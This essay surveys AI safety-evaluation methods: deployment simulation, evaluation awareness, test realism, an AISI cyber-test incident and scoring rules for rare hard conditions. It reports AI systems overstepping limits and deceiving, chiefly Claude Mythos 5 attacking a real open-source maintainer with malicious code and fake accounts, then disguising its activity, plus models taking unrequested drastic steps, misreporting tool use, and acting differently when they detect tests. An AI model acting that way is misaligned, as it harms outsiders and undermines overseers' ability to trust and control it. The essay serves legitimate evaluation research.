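Researchers can search a model's reasoning and answers for signs that it recognizes a test, known as evaluation awareness, but they will miss any suspicion the model doesn't put into words. They can also show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, though the question may lead the model to notice things it would otherwise overlook. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound on awareness and the second as closer to an upper bound.

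Recognising a test doesn't spoil the result unless the model also acts on it. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate u when it takes its situation to be real and at a rate k when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in a share a of the test runs and a share d of real conversations. Then

rate in the test − rate in real use = (a − d) × (k − u)

If u is 10%, k is zero, a is 80% and d is zero, the model misbehaves 2% of the time in the test and 10% of the time in real use. The error disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test (k = u). It also disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings (a = d), which is what most of the methods below try to achieve. The formula is a simplification, because u and k may also differ between the test and real use.

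A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In the SayDo robot tests, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely less often when it suspected it was being tested, so a test would make it look too safe. But a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do unsafe things it would otherwise avoid.

### Replaying real conversations

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers described deployment simulation, a way to make tests resemble real use by starting from real conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

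The researchers take a random sample of messages that people sent to an existing model, such as GPT-5.2, after software has removed identifying details. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the unreleased model, such as GPT-5.4, write the next reply. An automated auditor searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any important ones to their existing list. They settle on a grading instruction for each kind and have another model count how often it occurs. If 12 in every 100,000 replies deceive the user about a tool, for example, the forecast for real use is 12 per 100,000. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

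The method simulates only one reply in each conversation, so it can't capture how a user would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, some involving forbidden content and others actions such as deceiving the user. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply best to ordinary chat.

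### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

Deployment simulation was much better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right 92% of the time, and the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time. Across all kinds of misbehaviour with changes that large, deployment simulation was right 84% of the time.

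Deployment simulation also predicted the rates themselves fairly well. Across three releases, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. But some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and anyone who knew which ones would also get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall. Deployment simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Among the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it gave the better forecast for eight, so it is mainly useful for warning developers about changes.

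The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's rather than from using an older model's conversations. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The auditor did better with calculator hacking when that behaviour was new. An audit of simulated conversations for GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, would have found the problem before release. However, this is only one success,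 and the researchers tested it afterwards.

### Could the model tell?

Williams and colleagues then measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test, both in real conversations and in handcrafted alignment tests, which are meant to reveal whether a model will scheme or cheat.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Handcrafted alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.38% | at least 98.9% |
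| The model reasons that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 62–76% |

In the last two rows, the rates in handcrafted tests were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as high as in real conversations. In simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, so a was close to d in the formula.

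Ordinary capability tests were also easy for the model to recognise, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

This comparison favoured deployment simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations in which the earlier replies were its own. A new model might detect that an older model's replies don't sound like its own.

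### Copying a coding agent's surroundings

A chat transcript contains most of what a model needs to write the next reply. A coding agent's next step also depends on files, programs and online services that may have changed since the session was recorded. Developers can rarely rebuild all of these exactly, and an unreleased agent given access to the live systems could cause the harm they are testing for.

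Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. They gave this simulator the tool results from the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to online services. A judge model was then shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had them all, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The judge and the simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might still have noticed differences.

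AISI had tried something similar in April 2026 with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, worked out which tools and instructions Claude Code gives a model and built an imitation. The imitation ran on Petri, an open-source auditing program in which one model plays the user and invents the tool results for the model under test. They then fed summaries of the tasks in the real records into the imitation. When Claude models were asked to pick which of two transcripts came from a test, the best was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

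The same imitation was less convincing when the task looked suspicious. Souly and colleagues asked models to help with AI safety research that the models might want to sabotage, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. The researchers found no sabotage, but every model they asked could tell these scenarios from ordinary coding work more often than not. The models often pointed out that the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

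Better tools and more natural messages can't hide that a task is strange. Souly and colleagues think this kind of awareness may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do such high-stakes work in real use. But they point out that a model given the same work in real use would also be suspicious. In the formula, d would rise along with a, so the test could still be a reasonable guide.

### Spending more computing on realism

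In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues tested two ways to make Petri's scenarios more realistic. The first, which they call DISH, runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and intercepts the messages between the software and the model. The second, critique refinement, uses more computing on each message or tool result that Petri generates. The auditing model writes four versions and revises each twice, using advice from a copy of the tested model about what looks fake. The copy then picks the most convincing version.

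The researchers measured realism by showing a copy of the tested model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use. The table shows how often it picked the test transcript as more realistic. Again, 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Tested model | General scenarios, ordinary Petri | General scenarios, critique refinement | Coding scenarios, ordinary Petri | Coding scenarios, DISH |
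|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

In the coding scenarios, combining the two methods worked best for every model, but GPT-5.5 still preferred the test only 9% of the time. Critique refinement made models mention tests less often, but DISH alone did not.

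Many of these scenarios involved unusual tasks, so the researchers also started tests from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. The best single method still scored below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In April, AISI had come much closer to 50% on ordinary tasks. Newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, though the two studies used different comparisons as well as different models.

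More realistic scenarios also changed which kinds of misbehaviour the tests found. In the ordinary tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. In these tests, it typically had documents proving wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had nobody to turn to. The realistic versions didn't combine all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

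Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed in the other direction, refusing when a scenario openly announced the harm but often going along when the harm was part of routine work, even after noticing the problem in its reasoning. Developers who relied on the unrealistic tests might have spent their effort on GPT-5.5's emails to regulators and never learned that Sonnet 4.6 needed work on harm hidden in routine tasks. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a test's realism can affect which safety properties developers work on.

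Making tests more realistic has drawbacks, however. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer tests with more attempts, they found more misbehaviour, but in less realistic conversations. Critique refinement also tends to move a scenario away from what the tester wanted to examine, especially with GPT-5.5. Because the tested model helps design its own test, it could in principle steer the test away from its weaknesses, although the researchers saw no sign of this.

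### What old conversations leave out

Old conversations contain few examples of rare dangers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of N conversations is about

1 − e^(−N / 10,000,000)

If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million has about a 10% chance of including it, and a test would need about 30 million for a 95% chance. Developers could include a larger share of risky conversations than real use does and correct the estimate for the difference, but only if they can tell in advance which conversations are risky.

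The method also doesn't help with uses that don't exist yet. People will give a more capable model jobs that they never gave the old one, and developers will connect it to new tools. The forecasts for the GPT-5 series worked across similar chat models, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would handle a sudden change in what models can do.

In the earlier model of effort, a random sample of traffic weights each condition by how often it occurs. That is sensible for forecasting common problems, but a developer who worked only to improve the forecast would have almost no reason to prevent a rare catastrophe. Williams and colleagues say developers still need other tests for such dangers.

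Outside testers can't sample recent conversations as the developer can. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That makes public data a useful rough check, at least for chat.

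### A cyber test on the open internet

A realistic test can be dangerous, as AISI found in July 2026 while measuring how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

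AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. In ten of the runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only by invitation, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

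In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI accepted that its choices had partly made this possible. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible by permitted means. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. But agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

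Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and reported that Mythos 5 had acted outside the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic's earlier *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed this and other incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

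The opposite happened in the other incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a testing partner's software told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet, and it broke into real systems.

### Did the model think it was a simulation?

During AISI's test, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model attacked because it believed these people weren't real. They replayed the test offline from just before the model submitted the malicious code, with another model inventing the tool results. Long-running agents work from summaries of their earlier work, so the researchers added to the summary up to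 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and outside its task. When the investigators instead let it continue the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

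The model also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, even though many human programmers use such assistants. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The belief in a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than the cause of the attack, although the investigators had to rely on what the model wrote about itself.

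They also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or less. The rates for Anthropic's newer models were 1% for Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

Those newer models also suspected a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The formula gives the same score to a model that never attacks (u = 0) and one that always suspects a test and behaves well when it does (a = 1 and k = 0). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't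 confidently attribute it to better alignment.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack less often if it thought the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to take such attacks seriously, because models sometimes think they are in a simulation during real use too. In July, for example, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real people.

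### What realism costs

AISI has since begun adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a run and finer controls on network access. Its staff must now justify giving an agent internet access. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves.

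These precautions are necessary, but they make it harder to keep tests realistic. The follow-up scenarios were safe because their internet was simulated, but GPT-6 Astra usually recognized the simulation. Giving the tool simulator read-only access to real services, as OpenAI did, might be a reasonable compromise. An agent could then see results based on a real software project, but it couldn't submit code or message anyone.

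Blocking an action can also hide what the model would have done. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to create an account. Claude Opus 5 more often reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside its task. If testers counted only completed attacks, a tightly closed environment could make the two models look equally safe. To tell them apart, testers would also have to record what each model attempted and why it stopped.

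## How can a score be made to depend on hard conditions?

Even a realistic test of hard conditions does little to steer developers if the final score averages those conditions away. Suppose that 98% of trials are easy and a system passes 99% of them, while it passes only 40% of the hard ones. Its average is

0.98 × 99% + 0.02 × 40% = 97.8%

Raising the hard pass rate by 50 points, to 90%, would add 1.0 point to this average, and raising the easy pass rate by one point would add almost as much. A customer who saw only the average couldn't tell which the developer had done.

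### Alternatives to the average

The simplest remedy is to publish a pass rate for each condition. Then nobody has to decide how much snow matters compared with sunshine, and a buyer in Denver can look up the snow figure. But people who want a ranking will combine the figures anyway, so the test's designer may prefer to choose how they are combined.

A designer can score a system by its pass rate in the condition it handles worst, called the worst-group score. Another option is to require a minimum pass rate in each condition before the average counts. The designer can also estimate expected harm by multiplying each condition's failure rate by how often the condition occurs and how much damage a failure does there.

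Developers would respond to these rules quite differently. In the earlier model of effort, a car initially passed 70% of dry-road trials and 20% of snow trials, and its developer had ten months to improve it. The table assumes that snow makes up 2% of driving. In the formulas, p is the pass rate in condition c, q is that condition's share of driving, and s is the severity of a failure.

| Scoring rule | Formula | Developer's best use of ten months | Final pass rates (dry / snow) |
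|---|---|---|---|
| average | Σ q_c × p_c | all dry-road work | 90% / 25% |
| worst group | min over c of p_c | all snow work | 70% / 60% |
| average, with at least 50% required in snow | Σ q_c × p_c, if p_snow ≥ 50% | about seven months on snow, then dry roads | 76% / 50% |
| expected harm, with failures in snow 50 times as severe | Σ q_c × s_c × (1 − p_c), lower is better | all snow work | 70% / 60% |

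A required minimum is the easiest of these to explain, and IIHS used one when it made a passenger-side rating a condition of its top award. But a developer who has reached the minimum has no further reason to work on snow. Scoring by expected harm has no such cut-off, though the result depends on how severe each kind of failure is rated. In this example, the developer would ignore snow unless failures there were rated at least 28 times as bad as failures on dry roads.

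The worst-group score needs neither a threshold nor a severity figure. But if one condition is too hard for every current system, all of them will score badly, and improvements in other conditions won't raise their scores. A designer could reduce this problem by measuring how far each system falls short of the best result achieved in that condition.

Safety benchmarks often combine these approaches. *AILuminate* (2025) describes version 1.0 of a chatbot benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and researchers. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards, regardless of how common each hazard is in real use. It grades each hazard separately, but the overall grade pools all 12,000 answers, and a system with less than 0.1% unsafe answers is rated "Excellent". A chatbot could therefore give 11 unsafe answers, all about suicide and self-harm, and still be rated Excellent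 overall. Its 1.1% failure rate for that hazard would show up only in the separate grade.

### What worst-group scores have achieved

Researchers in image and text classification have used worst-group scores for years. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets in which models are used under different conditions from those they were trained in, such as in a new hospital or another part of the world. In one dataset, a model judges whether online comments are toxic. The comments are grouped by whether they are toxic and which of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, they mention. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 92.2%, but accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%.

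Developers can also train a model directly on its worst group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) writes the goal as

min over f of [ max over λ of Σ λ_g × L_g(f) ]

Here f is the model, L_g is its average error on group g, and the weights λ add up to one. The sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest error, so the model can lower the result only by improving on that group. The size of each group in the training data no longer affects the result. In medical data, that size may depend only on which tests doctors happened to order.

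Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, reported gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy, but only after they stopped the models from fitting the training data too closely. A large network can memorise its training examples, which leaves no training errors in any group for group DRO to reduce. In tests by Koh and colleagues, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments from 56.0% to 70.0% but did not improve results on any of the other nine datasets.

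Later work has mostly confirmed that the method helps only in some situations. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. The methods helped when a model had learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising a bird by its background, or when one of the possible answers was rare. They helped little or not at all when the test contained kinds of example missing from training. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which giving rare groups more weight was no better than well-tuned ordinary training on most real datasets. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO still helped on most datasets, though less than some newer corrections.

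Interest in giving hard cases more weight has revived with language models. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often a model currently solved them and put more weight on the groups with the highest error. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9–13% in relative terms. Because the problems were grouped by difficulty rather than danger, the result provides little evidence about safety.

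Training produces many versions of a model, and a developer keeps the one with the best score. *Change is Hard* compared several scores for making this choice on six datasets, measuring each against an ideal choice that always found the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. Choosing by average accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal, and 31 points below on a set of chest X-rays. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class (the answer the model gets right least often) came within 1.8 points of the ideal on average. The training was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the score.

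Yang and colleagues still advise against relying on worst-group accuracy alone. Models that did better on it tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning more of their alarms were false. In a hospital, that could send healthy people for unnecessary treatment.

### How often and how badly

Yu and colleagues, who reviewed the 210 safety benchmarks, propose a way to take account of how common each danger is. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of such requests in real conversations:

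expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and prevalence figures from WildChat. But two of the four results in their main table are wrong. The table below converts their figures to cases per 100,000 requests and recalculates the results.

| Category | Requests of this kind | Refusal rate in the main table | Unrefused, as printed | Unrefused, recalculated | Unrefused, using the appendix's refusal rates |
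|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 97.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate | 140 | 95.1% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 790 | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

According to the appendix, the main table swapped the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The table therefore shows violence as about ten times as common as sexual content among the unrefused requests, when sexual content is actually the more common by that factor. The corrected figures support the paper's argument because the two categories have similar refusal rates but expected frequencies that differ by a factor of nearly ten.

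They also show the danger of scoring by prevalence alone. By this measure, unrefused requests for sexual content count about 1,000 times as much as unrefused requests about self-harm. A developer trying to reduce the total would leave self-harm until last, although a single bad answer about self-harm could contribute to a death. AILuminate, by contrast, treats sexual content as a hazard only in some settings, such as products for children.

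Yu and colleagues therefore add severity as a third factor. In one example, they estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users if 0.6% of relevant attacks on its model succeeded. With a typical court award of about $32,000, the expected cost is around $10,000 a year. If the model behaves the same way but the award is near the top of the historical range, $2.9 million, the cost is about a hundred times as high.

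Past court awards give some basis for estimating the harm from copyright violations. For a catastrophe that has never happened, both the likelihood and the severity are guesses, so their product looks precise but depends almost entirely on guesswork. A required minimum is easier to defend in such cases, because people can agree that a model must not help with a biological weapon without agreeing on how many rude answers would be equally bad.

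Weighting by use can also mislead comparisons between models. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate is useful for deciding where an improvement would help the most people, but it doesn't mean Claude Sonnet 5 is safer for an individual teenager.

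### What a clean record leaves open

A score for hard conditions also needs enough hard trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. If no complications occur in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true complication rate is about 3/n. A system with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%.

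If only 2% of those trials were hard, there were six of them. The 3/n rule doesn't work for so few, but the exact limit is the failure rate p at which six passes in a row would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

The system could fail more than a third of hard trials and still have a reasonable chance of a perfect record. Guidance from the University of York uses a probability of 2.5%, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 46%. To bring that limit down to 1% for hard conditions, testers would need about 300 hard trials, or about 15,000 trials in total if they took them at random.

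These limits also assume that the trials are independent. Driving through the same snowy junction 300 times provides good evidence about that junction but much less about driving in snow generally. According to ExecutiveGov, a 2026 NIST publication similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

Small samples are a particular problem for worst-group scores, because the lowest of many noisy results is often low by chance. Suppose a system truly passes 90% of trials in each of ten conditions, and testers run 20 trials in each. There is about a 76% chance that at least one condition will show a pass rate of 80% or less. For a dataset of product reviews by thousands of people, Koh and colleagues used the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile instead of the single worst result.

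Language models add another source of chance, since the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 82% of prompt-model combinations showed no failure in three attempts. Three attempts without a failure are weak evidence of safety for a prompt that people may send thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

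### Testing hard cases more often

Testers can get enough hard trials by including far more of them than real use would. They can still recover the overall rate afterwards by giving each trial a weight:

weight = share of the condition in real use / share of the condition in the test

Take the system from the start of this section and test it on 500 easy trials and 500 hard ones. It fails 5 of the easy trials and 300 of the hard ones, a raw failure rate of 30.5%. Each easy trial gets a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96, and each hard trial 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. The corrected failure rate is

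(5 × 1.96 + 300 × 0.04) / 1,000 = 2.2%

This matches the original average of 97.8%, and the testers now also have a good estimate for hard conditions. But the corrected figure has the same averaging problem as the original, so it is suitable for forecasting the total number of failures. A score meant to steer developers should use the results from hard conditions directly.

Angell and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's answers. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the altered one. If h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate is the average of

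(probability under the original / probability under the altered version) × h

The results matched those of ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a risk of one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, even with no intention of attacking the model, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another.

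Testers who can't alter the model can still choose which prompts to repeat. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) took prompts that had produced no failures in five attempts and ranked them by their wording and their similarity to other prompts. Repeating the top 10% uncovered 25% of the hidden failures in one model and 19% in another, compared with about 10% expected from a random choice.

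### Stale and artificial tests

A set of hard cases doesn't stay hard. Dehghani and colleagues describe a life cycle in which researchers adopt a benchmark, largely solve it, and then compete over tiny gains until somebody releases a harder version. Training can also change which cases are hard. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the data source on which a language model does worst changes as the model learns, so a list of an early version's weaknesses may be out of date by release.

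Keeping a test hidden slows attempts to game it. MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts confidential and gives developers a separate practice set drawn at random from the same pool. It also holds prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the official set. If a chatbot does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the old ones. MLCommons keeps its judging models secret too, because a developer could otherwise use them to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the underlying model safe.

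NIST (2026) goes further with AITE, a programme that began in July. Developers submit their models for testing on data that never becomes public, and NIST publishes each score with a measure of its uncertainty. In the first three tasks, models analyse images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme doesn't yet test the dangers of frontier AI.

Keeping a test secret makes its mistakes harder to find. Readers can correct the swapped rows in Yu and colleagues' table only because the appendix gives the underlying numbers. A hidden test needs someone other than its designer to check the questions and scoring. Its owner can also publish questions once they are no longer in use.

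Hard tests can also be artificial, as tests of tiny changes to images often were. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists in each field to find changes that people face in practice, and kept only those that clearly made models perform worse. This ruled out several plausible candidates. In one dataset of driving images, for example, moving to a different location did not significantly reduce object recognition performance. Designers therefore have to measure which conditions are hard for a system instead of relying on what seems hard to a person.

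A low score in a new condition may also have little to do with unfamiliarity. Wheat is harder to count where it grows densely, even for a model trained in that region. Koh and colleagues compared a model trained only on older satellite images with one that had also seen recent images. On recent images from the worst region, the first was right 32.3% of the time and the second 48.6%. The 16-point gap estimates how much accuracy the first model lost to unfamiliar conditions, and the second model's remaining errors show how difficult the task was even with familiar images. Neither model would have come close to a required minimum of 80% in that region.

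### Credit for stopping, but not for giving up

The easiest way to avoid failures in hard conditions is to do nothing. A chatbot that refused all of AILuminate's prompts would get the top grade, just as an agent that did nothing would get the top score on the agent benchmarks that measure only safety.

*ADMITBench* (2026) tests the advice that language models give about industrial equipment. It scores advice for usefulness only if the advice first passes every safety check, and a convincing explanation can't make up for failing one. The benchmark also reports which checks failed and in which situations, since two systems with the same total may have different weaknesses.

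The same approach would work for driving in snow. Suppose three cars each attempt 100 snowy trips. The first stops safely at the start of every trip. The second completes 50 trips and stops safely during the other 50. The third completes 95 and crashes on five. The first two cars would tie on a score that counted only crashes, and the third would win on a score that counted only completed trips. If only cars with no crashes get credit for completed trips, the second car wins, and the developer of the first has a reason to improve it. By the 3/n rule, though, 100 trips without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of about 3%, so a real test would need many more trips.

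A test has to measure usefulness under the same hard conditions as safety. Otherwise a self-driving car could earn full credit by driving well in sunshine and stopping whenever it snowed. For a chatbot, the equivalent of snow is a harmless question that resembles a dangerous one, such as a parent's question about which household chemicals they should never mix.

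## Who should choose the test environments for frontier AI?

Good performance in hard conditions can raise a model's score only if the test includes those conditions. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually choose the test conditions themselves. Before releasing a model, they decide which tests to run, which tools and instructions to give the model, and which results to publish.

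*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. The companies used benchmarks for general knowledge, reasoning and common sense more often than safety benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. They may have run more safety tests internally without publishing them.

Researchers and the compilers of industry rankings also influence which tests get attention. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) gathered 522 prominent benchmarks from three groups: those in two industry indices, those the research community recognises, and those frontier developers report. The groups had 593 entries combined, so at most 71 benchmarks appear in more than one. In this sample, which was not meant to be complete, developers therefore do not report many of the benchmarks that researchers consider important.

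### Who makes the tests?

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) found that between 2015 and 2020, machine-learning researchers working on the same task increasingly relied on the same few datasets. The most widely used datasets came from a small number of elite institutions.

*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) is a newer count, based on a public registry of 248 language-model benchmarks. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of them. The researchers also scored each benchmark's influence from its citations and its popularity among programmers, and divided the score among the institutions behind it. They report that the top institution held about 31% of all influence and the top three held nearly half, while the top model developer produced about 17% of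 the models in their data.

The figures for the top institutions don't fit the paper's other results. It also gives the sum of all the institutions' squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, as about 0.042. A single institution with 31% would contribute 0.31² ≈ 0.096, more than twice the reported total. If 0.042 is correct, the top three together could hold at most

√(3 × 0.042) ≈ 35%

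The affiliations are uncertain too, because a language model inferred them from each author's name and the paper's title and year. Influence over public benchmarks is probably concentrated, but the "nearly half" figure isn't established. The registry also leaves out private tests, which matter most for release decisions.

Some of those private tests come from independent evaluators such as METR and from government bodies such as the UK's AISI and America's NIST. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office receives developers' own safety reports. AISI has no regulation to enforce, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

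### A mathematics test that OpenAI paid for

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and advertised the model's score on FrontierMath. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

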